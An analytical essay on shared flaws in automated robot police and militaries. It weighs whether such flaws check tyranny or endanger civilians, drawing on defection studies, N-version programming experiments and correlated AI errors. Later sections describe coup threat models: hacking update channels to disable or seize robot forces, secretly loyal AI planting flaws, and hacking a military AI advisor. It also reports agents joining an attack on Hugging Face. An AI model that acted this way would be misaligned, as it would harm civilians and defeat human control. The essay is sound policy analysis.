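# Shared flaws in automated security forces: a check on tyranny or a danger to civilians?

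## What is a common-mode flaw, and why does it matter for a force made of machines?

A common-mode flaw, a term from engineering, is one defect present in many units, so that a single cause can make them all fail together. Suppose a hotel fits the same flawed electronic lock to all 300 of its doors. A thief who learns to open one door can open every door, and a fault in the lock's clock can shut out every guest on the same night. Neither is likely on a street where each household bought its own lock.

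A common-mode flaw need not make failures more common on average. Take 1,000 machines, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about ten will fail on a typical day, and the chance of losing more than thirty at once is below one in a million. If every failure comes instead from one shared defect, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 machines fail together on one day in 100, on average, and none fail on the other days.

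Common-mode flaws matter for police forces and armies because governments have begun to buy machines for both, and machines bought in bulk tend to be alike. A homogeneous force is one whose units share software, hardware, a control channel or models (trained programs that, for example, recognise objects in a camera image). People disagree about whether a common-mode flaw in such a force would put the public in danger or protect it from a tyrant. The disagreement starts from the fact that human soldiers and police officers can refuse orders.

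### Why rulers have needed willing enforcers

Governments have nearly always been far better armed than the people they rule, yet revolutions keep succeeding. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt explained that the state's superiority lasts only as long as soldiers and police obey and are prepared to use their weapons. Even a totalitarian ruler, she wrote, needs secret police and informers. The one possible exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased.

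A recent case shows refusal on a small scale. In 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. The law professor Matthew Tokson recounts in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) that staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and that the soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman seized one soldier's rifle, he pulled it back and pointed it at her, but he backed down after she asked whether he was not ashamed.

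*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, is the best-known attempt to measure how much such refusals matter. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to end a regime, expel an occupier or win a territory's independence. Nonviolent campaigns reached their stated goal 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth propose that this is partly because soldiers and police find it harder to shoot at unarmed crowds than at people shooting at them, and risk less by changing sides.

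They then looked at defections by the security forces. Among 234 campaigns that regimes met with violence, defections multiplied the odds of success against failure by about 4.4, after controlling for factors such as how democratic the regime was and how long the campaign lasted. That would raise a one-in-five chance of success to slightly better than even. This calculation leaves out partial successes, which the study counts separately. In a further analysis, the multiplier was 46.5 among 94 nonviolent campaigns, which would raise the same one-in-five chance to more than nine in ten. Among 173 violent campaigns it was about 2, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

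A multiplier of 46 drawn from 94 cases is better evidence that defections go with success than of how strongly they do. A review in E-International Relations of Stephan and Chenoweth's later book, also called *Why Civil Resistance Works*, gives a more modest figure: defections raise the probability of success by 60 per cent. The 2008 study also has only one observation per campaign, taken at its peak, and Stephan and Chenoweth say that this design cannot establish causes. Defections may bring down a regime, or soldiers may desert one that they can see is already falling. Defection is also not always needed, since it occurred in only about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns. And the data leave out movements that a state crushed early. If the police mostly obeyed in those cases, the study may understate how much obedience helps a ruler.

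### What changes when machines do the enforcing

Tokson argues that automated policing favours autocrats. An automated force needs far fewer people to run it, so a would-be ruler has fewer people to win over. At the extreme, one person controlling the system could dominate an area without any human allies. Machines also carry out orders without hesitation or shame, and a fully automated system has no human employees who could document and report abuses. Automated policing is cheaper as well, because cameras and patrol robots can watch a large area without a large payroll.

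Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 essay for the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva. She starts from a theory of political survival associated with the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, in which a leader stays in office by satisfying a "winning coalition", the supporters the leader cannot do without. The leader has to keep the people who carry out the regime's violence content with pay, status or favours, but does not have to reward autonomous weapons. A leader who owns enough of these weapons could frighten the rest of the coalition into support instead of rewarding them for it, as earlier leaders had to. Forethought, a research organisation, has since applied much the same reasoning to coups.

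Roff considers two objections. The first is that rulers need large bureaucracies whatever weapons they hold, and the people in them want something in return. The second is that rule by terror rarely lasts. She partly accepts both but replies that every past system of oppression relied on fickle human beings, so history is a poor guide to one that does not. How far this reply succeeds depends on how much of the state a ruler could automate, since an army of robots would not replace the people who collect taxes and run ports.

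However, a ruler may not need complete automation. A reader's comment under Roff's essay describes riot-control robots that still need remote human operators. The ruler would still depend on these operators, but they could be a much smaller group than the riot police they replace. They would also be easier to supervise, because they would sit in a handful of buildings, everything they did would be digitally recorded, and a few armed loyalists could watch many of them.

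Software also may not obey every order. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, discusses the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. It instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. However, a written instruction does not prove that Claude would refuse, and a ruler who commissions his own machines has little reason to want them built to refuse such orders.

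### How far automation has come

Police robots in late 2026 mostly watch, warn and direct traffic. The largest reported deployments are in China. Hangzhou put a squad of traffic robots on its streets on 1 May 2026. According to local police figures reported by the Italian news agency LaPresse in *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026), by September the robots had deterred more than 230,000 traffic violations and cut the pressure on officers at main junctions by 30 to 50 per cent at peak hours. By then, the squad's functions had also been completely upgraded.

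The authorities in Bantian, a district of Shenzhen, opened a robotic police station in September with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and self-driving patrol cars. Officials say the machines assist officers and do not replace them, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet Fraza, in *Роботи-поліцейські почали патрулювати вулиці Шеньчженя*, found nothing in the published information to show that they may detain people or use force on their own. But Tokson describes other Chinese police robots that knock suspects over or fire nets at them. Elsewhere, the number of robots is small. Africanews's *Venezuela deploys robotic dogs for patrols in Caracas* (2026) reports that Chacao, a wealthy municipality in Caracas, introduced two robot dogs in March that send pictures to a command centre. New York, Los Angeles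 and several other American cities have used similar machines.

Armies have gone further and used autonomous weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross defines as weapons that, once activated, can select a target and apply force to it without further human intervention. The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz dates the first probable deaths from such weapons to 2024, when a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine (*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026). On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A *New York Times* investigation found that operators had directed the drone to the station and that its onboard software then picked the specific target, apparently some propane tanks (summarised in Outlook India, *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, 2026). Such accounts need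 some caution, because public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

The legal limits remain unsettled. British defence officials were considering in June whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose the target, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). In November a United Nations conference in Geneva gave governments two more years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic expects these weapons to spread from war to law enforcement and border control (*Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). No deployment described here is a police force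 that could subdue a city without human officers, so the argument over shared flaws is largely about forces that do not exist yet.

### One flaw, three kinds of failure

Imagine a city policed entirely by 2,000 armed robots of a single make. They run the same software and use the same model to tell armed people from unarmed ones. New software, models and settings reach all of them through one update channel. The program that installs these updates has a flaw. It accepts any file without checking who sent it or whether it is fit for use.

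One morning the manufacturer sends out a damaged file. All 2,000 robots restart, fail to load it and stand still in the street. This is a stoppage, a failure in which units stop working and do nothing. An opponent of the city's government who had access to the channel might cause one deliberately by sending a file of meaningless data.

A more ambitious intruder could send a file that replaces the list of people whose orders the robots follow. This is a takeover, in which the robots keep working but obey someone other than their owner. They would still patrol, and people on the street would see no difference. The intruder might be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or an officer planning a coup. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to stop, enter or control a system.

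In the third case, a technician at the manufacturer mistakenly sends the robots settings from a laboratory test, which make the recognition model count any dark object in a person's hand as a gun. Within minutes, robots across the city are attacking people holding telephones and umbrellas. This is a misdirected force, a failure in which units use force on people no one meant them to harm.

The same flaw, reaching every unit at the same speed, can have very different consequences for residents. Robots that stop hurt nobody themselves, although a city without police has other problems. After a takeover, the outcome depends almost entirely on who controls the robots and what they want. Someone who sends a crude file hoping to stop the robots also cannot be certain that it won't cause a different failure instead.

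### A check or a danger

Those who see a shared flaw as a check on tyranny argue that it could partly replace mass defection, which has helped to bring down many regimes. Soldiers may defect out of conscience or self-interest, but that check is lost if they are replaced by machines that cannot refuse orders. A homogeneous force of machines can, however, fail everywhere within the hour. A dissident programmer, a disaffected insider or a foreign state that knew of one flaw could disable the whole force without having to persuade thousands of soldiers one at a time. A ruler who understood this could never be entirely sure of his force, and might govern with more restraint or keep some human troops, whom he would have to keep content.

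Those who see shared flaws as a danger argue that one bad update or one intruder could turn every unit on civilians at once, with no soldier there to refuse to fire. Human forces make terrible mistakes too, but people differ in training, temperament and judgement, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued that this variety helps keep one person's error from becoming everyone's. The danger does not depend on who governs, so a democracy that buys a homogeneous force in good faith exposes its citizens to it just as a dictatorship does. On this view, the sensible course is to find and remove shared flaws wherever they are.

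Human forces can also fail together. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large-scale, systematic breakdowns in carrying out a regime's orders as defections, and left out routine desertion by individuals. Arendt recalled that in the Hungarian Revolution the state's weapons changed hands within a few hours.

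## Would identical machines really all fail together?

Whether identical machines fail together, as both sides of the argument assume, depends on what they share and whether the trigger for a flaw reaches all of them at once. A damaged update reaches every machine on the same morning, but a recognition error may appear in different machines at different times. Suppose all 2,000 robots in the imagined city mistake a folded umbrella for a rifle. In dry weather, only a few would encounter an umbrella and make the mistake, but on the first wet day robots all over the city would make it.

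### What the machines can share

Two robots can have parts in common at several levels, or layers, and a flaw in each layer has different consequences.

| Shared layer | Example of a flaw | What happens across the force |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A motor controller overheats above 40°C | Units working outdoors stop in the same heatwave |
| Operating system | A certain network message crashes it or lets a stranger in | Anyone who can send the message can stop or enter every unit it reaches |
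| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The model takes umbrellas for rifles | Every unit makes the same mistake when it meets the same object |
| Training data | The pictures include few people on crutches | Models from several makers misjudge the same people |
| Update channel | The installer accepts any file | One file can stop, take over or misdirect every unit |
| Login keys | All units accept the same secret key | Whoever copies the key from one unit can give orders to the rest |
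| Communications | All units depend on one radio network | A jammer or network fault cuts off every unit in range |

Designers decide what the robots do when they lose communications. If the robots are built to stop, jamming will stop them. If they are built to carry on with their last orders, nobody can call them back.

The number of manufacturers is a poor measure of how much a force's machines have in common. A city might buy half its robots from one company and half from a rival, yet both halves might use the same chip, operating system and mobile network. Their AI models may overlap too. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what AI systems can share when they write, protect and test software. Changing the vendor usually changes the training method, but the new vendor may have started from the same earlier model and probably used much of the same public data. An input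 designed to fool one model may then fool the other.

### Why a small common cause matters

Reliability engineers often describe partly shared failures with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each unit's failures come from a common cause that makes every unit fail at once, and that the remaining fraction, 1 − β, occur independently.

Suppose 1,000 units each have a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given day. The common cause occurs with probability β × 0.001 and makes all 1,000 units fail, so it adds an average of β failures a day. Independent failures add an average of 1 − β. The total averages one failure a day whatever the value of β.

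The chance of losing the whole force in a day, however, depends on β. If β is zero, the chance is 0.001 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. If β is 0.05, it is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, which is about once in 55 years. If β is 0.5, it is 1 in 2,000, or about once in five and a half years.

An operator could easily miss a β of 0.05. In a year without a common failure, the operator would log about 347 breakdowns, compared with 365 if every failure were independent, but chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 19 in either direction. The force would also have roughly a five-in-six chance of going its first ten years without a common failure. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence that the units do not share a serious flaw.

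The model is simpler than reality because every common-cause fault in it disables all the robots. A real fault might spare robots that were charging or had not yet installed the latest software. The two values of β are also only illustrations, since no robot force exists to measure. More importantly, β describes accidents, so the one-in-20,000 daily chance does not apply to someone who has found a shared flaw and can choose when to exploit it.

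Buying more robots does not dilute the common cause. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove this for fleets of AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In their model, the harm from each agent is the sum of a shock that hits the whole fleet and a fault of the agent's own. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average outcome over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the harm per agent approaches

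M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

where M is the harm that the shock does to each agent, p is the probability of the shock, 1 − τ is the fraction of worst cases chosen, and μ is the average harm from independent faults. (The shock must be no more common than the chosen worst cases.) The number of agents does not appear in the formula.

For the robots, let M be the loss of one unit and look at the worst one day in 1,000. With β at 0.05, p is 0.00005 and the first term comes to 0.05, so an average of about 5 per cent of the force fails on those worst days, whether it has ten thousand robots or ten million. Every robot fails on about one in twenty of those days, and little happens on the rest. With no common cause, a force of a million would have about 1,000 failures on a normal day and only about 1,100 on its worst day in 1,000.

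Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, compare this to lending. A bank can lend to many borrowers to limit the harm from any one default, but a recession hits them all. The theorem shows that size is no protection against such a shock, but it assumes the shock exists and so does not show that any real fleet faces one. Size may even make matters worse, since a larger fleet is a bigger prize for an attacker and finding the flaw may take no more effort.

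### Separately written programs make the same mistakes

One way to avoid shared flaws in software is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each failed independently on one input in 1,000, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

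In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

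The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 handled more than 99.9 per cent of the cases correctly. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the common faults appeared in programs from both universities.

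Some of these faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. The students made these mistakes without copying each other, because people tended to go wrong on certain parts of the problem.

If two programs each fail on 1 per cent of inputs, and their failures are independent, they will fail together on 0.01 per cent. But if all the failures occur among the hardest 2 per cent of inputs, where each program has an even chance of failing, they will fail together on 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times as often. Each program still fails on 1 per cent of inputs overall.

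Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed what they did. The original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one short program written by students and concluded that several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

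Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They kept the specification, the 200-case entry test and the million random cases. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, in 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

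Changing the tool or the language did not eliminate shared failures. Ron and colleagues could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same cases. Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen conditions the program has to check, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

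Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Voting easily removes a program like that because the other two outvote it. Voting cannot remove a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. For a robot force, this suggests that using different versions protects well against one team's blunder but less well against mistakes that many teams would make.

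A manufacturer also couldn't use testing to establish whether two control programs would fail together. Systems that can kill people need extremely low failure rates, and joint failures should be rarer still, so observing them would take impracticably long tests. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such rates. Buyers therefore have to take any claim that two programs will never fail together largely on trust.

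### AI models from different companies also err together

The programs in these experiments followed explicit rules. A robot that identifies people and weapons would rely on trained models, whose errors are harder to trace to a particular line of code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models, which are AI models that produce text. They measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected at random.

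Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company made them. A government that chose the best model from each of several suppliers might therefore get less variety than it expected. Some of the overlap was also hard to foresee. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

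Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because people would also tend to pick a tempting wrong answer. A comparison with random choice cannot separate this effect from blind spots specific to AI. But the cause would matter little to someone whom every robot in a mixed force wrongly flagged as a threat.

Asking several models to vote may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but it was often outvoted. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

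Models that talk to each other can become more alike. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set up groups of AI agents that discussed a task over several rounds in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. When agents reviewed computer code together, the code had fewer security flaws overall, but certain flaws became more common. Mixing models from different developers did not remove the shared blind spots. In hiring tests, one biased agent influenced the others, and the bias remained after the researchers removed that agent.

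Police robots would have good reasons to exchange information, for example to warn each other about a gunman. Nagaraj and Lee show that this can create a common cause of failure even when every agent runs a different model, as long as agents rely on each other more in an emergency than on a normal day. One false alarm could then spread among robots that have no software in common.

These studies cover text and code, so they don't show how often vision models in different robots would make the same mistake on a street. But they make it unsafe to assume that robots with different models would err independently.

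### The argument over software monoculture

The case against relying on one system is older than today's AI. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance of desktop computers put computing as a whole at risk, much as one disease can ruin a whole crop of similar plants. The digital-rights organisation EDRi quotes their conclusion that the only way to stop such failures is to "avoid monoculture in computer operating systems". They also wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. Researchers have since extended the idea to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or the same parts. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) treat it as a danger even inside a single organisation that controls every agent it uses,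 as a police force would.

Variety helps most when a problem spreads from machine to machine. In a standard model of contagion that Nagaraj and Lee use, the outcome depends on how many others each compromised machine compromises on average. If the number is two, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80 per cent of a large fleet. If it is below one, the outbreak dies out. If the same fleet were an even mix of three makes and the exploit worked on only one of them, the average would fall from two to about 0.67, and the outbreak would die out. The benefit disappears if the exploit works on all three makes, and shrinks if an attacker has a separate exploit for each.

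The usual reply is that variety is expensive and brings flaws of its own. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that producing N independent versions of a program costs roughly N times as much as producing one. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write, but somebody still has to test and repair each of them. Knight and Leveson thought few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and noted that extra components can make a system less reliable overall.

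More versions also give an attacker more chances to find a way in. Suppose each make of robot has a 10 per cent chance each year of having a flaw that someone finds and uses. A force with one make has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. A force split evenly between two unrelated makes has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, but a 19 per cent chance of losing at least half. The split makes it ten times less likely that a ruler's whole force will stop, but it nearly doubles the risk that someone will turn a few hundred armed robots on a crowd.

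A designer could instead put two different programs inside each robot and have them check each other. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems of this kind. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed by too much. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A robot could likewise hold its fire unless both programs identified a threat. This would prevent many mistaken shootings, though not those where both programs made the same error. It would also make the robot easier to disable, because an opponent could stop it firing by confusing just one program.

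The two programs should also be of different types. Ghanem argues that fixed rule-based checks and mathematical proofs can catch errors that a second trained model would miss, though only the kinds of error they were designed to cover. For example, a fixed rule against firing inside a school still applies when a model fails to recognise a child, provided the robot's location data is correct.

### Copies that behave differently

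Mass-produced machines can also differ in ways that matter to an attacker. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble code to resist viruses and worms. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer, who had lost his job after the 2003 paper, felt "total vindication". Such scrambling places parts of a program at different addresses in each computer's memory, so an exploit that relies on a particular address may work on one machine and only crash the next. It is much cheaper than writing a second operating system. But it doesn't protect against a stolen login key, an installer that accepts any file, or a bad update from an authorised supplier, such as the update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of Windows computers in 2024.

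Even programs that share a mistake do not always fail at the same time. Four of the students' programs in the 1986 experiment compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. The error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times. The rest of each program affected when the mistake caused a failure. Identical robots would vary less than these programs did, but they would still differ in battery charge, position and camera view.

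AI agents can diverge further because their behaviour depends on what has happened to them so far. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in contact with one another took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A patrol robot with narrower software would have fewer ways to diverge from the others.

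A partial failure on that scale would still be very serious. Seven hundred armed robots could kill a great many people, and the other five hundred would still give a ruler an armed force.

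## Does a shared flaw make an automated regime easier to bring down?

A shared flaw can bring down a regime only if several other things also favor the opposition. Suppose an opponent of the government sends the damaged file to the imagined city's 2,000 robots, and they all stop. The next morning the government still has its ministries, courts, bank accounts and broadcasters, and its engineers are already working on the robots.

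### Five premises

The argument that a shared flaw is a check on tyranny needs five premises to hold in the same attempt:

1. The force has a common-mode flaw serious enough to stop or take over most of its units.
2. Someone opposed to the regime finds it.
3. That person can reach the units.
4. They act before anyone repairs the flaw.
5. The force stays down long enough for power to change hands.

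The first premise is technical. Large programs nearly always contain flaws, though few of those flaws would let anyone stop a whole force.

The second is partly technical, because finding such a flaw takes skill, though AI may supply much of it. Small Wars Journal (2026) treats Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026, as a sign that cyber conflict is moving from separate break-ins to a continuous search for flaws. The second is also political, because it depends on whether the finder opposes the regime and would risk prison to act. A programmer who finds a way to stop the ruler's robots could instead sell it, and the ruler might offer the most money.

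Reaching the units is mostly a technical problem. Robots that use no outside signals should be immune to hacking once they are on a mission, as Jonathan Roberts points out in *What Star Wars can teach us about the loyalty of robots*. But a ruler who wants to move his force around a city will probably keep some link to it, which an opponent may also be able to use.

The fourth premise depends on a technical question, how fast engineers can repair a flaw, and a political one, when the opponent chooses to act. If she stops the robots as soon as she can, there may be no protesters on the streets. If she waits for a general strike or the ruler's death, a routine update may remove the flaw first.

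The last premise is mostly political. Somebody has to be ready to take over the government, officials have to start obeying them, and any human guards the ruler has kept have to stand aside.

### What the odds look like

Suppose each of the five premises has a 50 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt succeeds is then 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. A supporter of the check can reply that the regime's opponents need to succeed only once. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.03125)^20, or about 47 per cent.

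The 50 per cent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of holding, one attempt succeeds about a third of the time, and at least one of twenty attempts is almost certain to succeed. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that any of the twenty attempts succeeds is about 0.6 per cent.

Even if AI hacking tools made it certain that an opponent would find any existing flaw, the chance of success for one attempt would rise only from about 3 to about 6 per cent, because the other four premises would still have to hold.

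Real attempts are also not independent, because some premises hold or fail for every attempt at once. If outsiders have no way to reach the robots on the first attempt, they probably have none on the twentieth. Suppose a single coin toss settles whether outsiders can reach the robots, while the other four premises are still tossed separately for each attempt. The chance of at least one success in twenty attempts then falls from 47 to about 36 per cent. If another single toss settles whether the opposition can take power, the chance falls to about 23 per cent.

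The regime also learns from each attempt, as its engineers look for the flaw and the police look for whoever used it. If each failure made the next attempt a tenth less likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 24 per cent. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, the overall chance would be only about 6 per cent, even with unlimited attempts.

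Opponents would also learn from an attack that stopped the robots for an hour, because it would show that it could be done. But the regime is better placed to use what it learns. Because its robots are identical, it can fix them all with one repair sent through the update channel, while its opponents are scattered and in hiding and may never find out why the attempt failed.

### Disabled machines and defecting soldiers

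A robot that stops is a smaller loss to a ruler than a soldier who changes sides. The ruler can restart the robot, but he has to persuade or force the soldier to come back. The soldier may also bring skills, equipment or information to the other side. Roberts gives the example of Benedict Arnold, an American general who defected during the War of Independence and then led British forces against the Americans. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his secret MiG-25 fighter to Japan and brought its technical manual with him. The Americans took the aircraft apart to study it.

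The opposition gains nothing from a stopped robot unless someone carries it away, and even then it may take a long time to become useful. In 2011 Iran recovered an almost intact American stealth drone, an RQ-170. Iran claimed to have lured it down with fake GPS signals, which American experts doubted. Roberts writes that Iran later appeared to have a squadron of drones based on it. Iran had a state's resources and several years, while a protest movement with a captured robot and a few days might manage to remove the gun or copy a login key.

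Defections can also damage a regime's legitimacy. When soldiers refuse to shoot, the public learns that people who served the regime no longer think it deserves their obedience. The public doesn't learn that from a software crash, which the ruler can call a technical fault or blame on foreign saboteurs. He may even gain support. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, includes a scenario in which a head of state attacks his own country's infrastructure, people blame a foreign power, and he uses the attack to justify emergency powers.

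A takeover is different because a dissident who gained control of all 2,000 robots would have an army within hours. But the country would then have a new person in charge of machines that cannot refuse orders. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, describes in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* how a military government in Ghana became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. He attributes this partly to soldiers being part of the society they rule. Unlike a government that wins power through mass defection, one that wins it by taking over robots does not depend on troops who have just shown that they can refuse orders.

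### How long the force has to stay down

If engineers can restart the robots remotely, the opposition may have only a few hours to act. If each robot needs an hour with a technician, and the city has 20 technicians working round the clock, the last robot will be back in service after about four days. The ruler also depends on those technicians turning up, so a stoppage gives a few people the power to refuse orders, as soldiers once could.

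Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Nobody wants to be on the losing side, so troops who hate a ruler keep obeying him as long as they believe everyone else will. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won.

On this theory, a citywide stoppage could badly damage a ruler. Every official and protester would see at the same moment that the ruler could not enforce his orders, and each would know that the others had seen it too. Scattered desertions do not have this effect, because the government can hide them.

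However, officials who expect the robots to be working again within days have good reason not to change sides. Changing sides becomes more dangerous as the repair gets closer, whereas when soldiers defect, each defection makes the next one safer. The opposition therefore needs people to believe that the robots will stay disabled, which is harder to achieve than disabling them.

### How the same flaw could help a coup

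The strongest objection to relying on a shared flaw as a check on tyranny is that it helps whoever is best at hacking, who may already have power. Forethought makes this argument in detail. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are usually loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Once autonomous machines are common in the armed forces, a plotter could hack them instead of winning soldiers over, disabling some machines and taking control of others.

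Forethought argues that someone could hack enough machines at the same time, though this may seem unlikely. A few company executives or senior officials might have sole access to AI that is much better at hacking than anyone else's. They could then find many flaws across different systems before anyone else knew about them.

Most of the machines might also have the same flaws. If one developer's AI systems were far better than others at military research, they might design most of a country's autonomous weapons and, in a rush, reuse the same software in many of them. A handful of flaws would then be enough to compromise most of the force. An AI system that was secretly loyal to one person might plant these flaws. Inspectors who checked the finished weapons for disloyalty could miss the flaws because they would look like ordinary bugs.

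In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president and a few senior officials keep the most advanced hacking tools to themselves while robots increasingly replace soldiers. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks his own country's military systems. He disables some, uses the rest to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

If military robots were built to refuse illegal orders, as Forethought wants, a commander-in-chief would need to hack his own army to make them carry out such orders. A shared flaw would give him a way to do that.

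A plotter would not need many robots. Forethought points out that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, that 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson says that control of 10 per cent of an automated force would be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. In the imagined city, that would mean seizing control of 200 robots and stopping the other 1,800.

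A stoppage can therefore do harm by clearing the way for a small armed group, which is better placed than a protest movement to exploit it. A crowd may need days to gather and agree on what it wants, while 200 robots could surround the parliament within an hour.

These examples are weaker evidence than they look. They come from countries without well-established democratic institutions, and the small groups could win only because the rest of the army stayed out. Forethought also says that today's military systems are not autonomous or common enough for anyone to stage a coup by hacking them, and its scenarios assume AI far more capable than today's.

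In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson contrasted soldiers with machines by saying that "you can't hack a human mind". He expects hacking to matter more for military power as digital systems take over important tasks. No exploit could make ten thousand soldiers change sides in a second, but a plotter could deceive them all at once if they relied on the same source of information. In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI system that advises most of the military, and it tells everyone that a coup already has broad support.

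Davidson's remark is also a reason to think shared flaws could check tyranny, because a dissident could not stop the ruler's robots if nobody could hack them.

### Are dictatorships more vulnerable than democracies?

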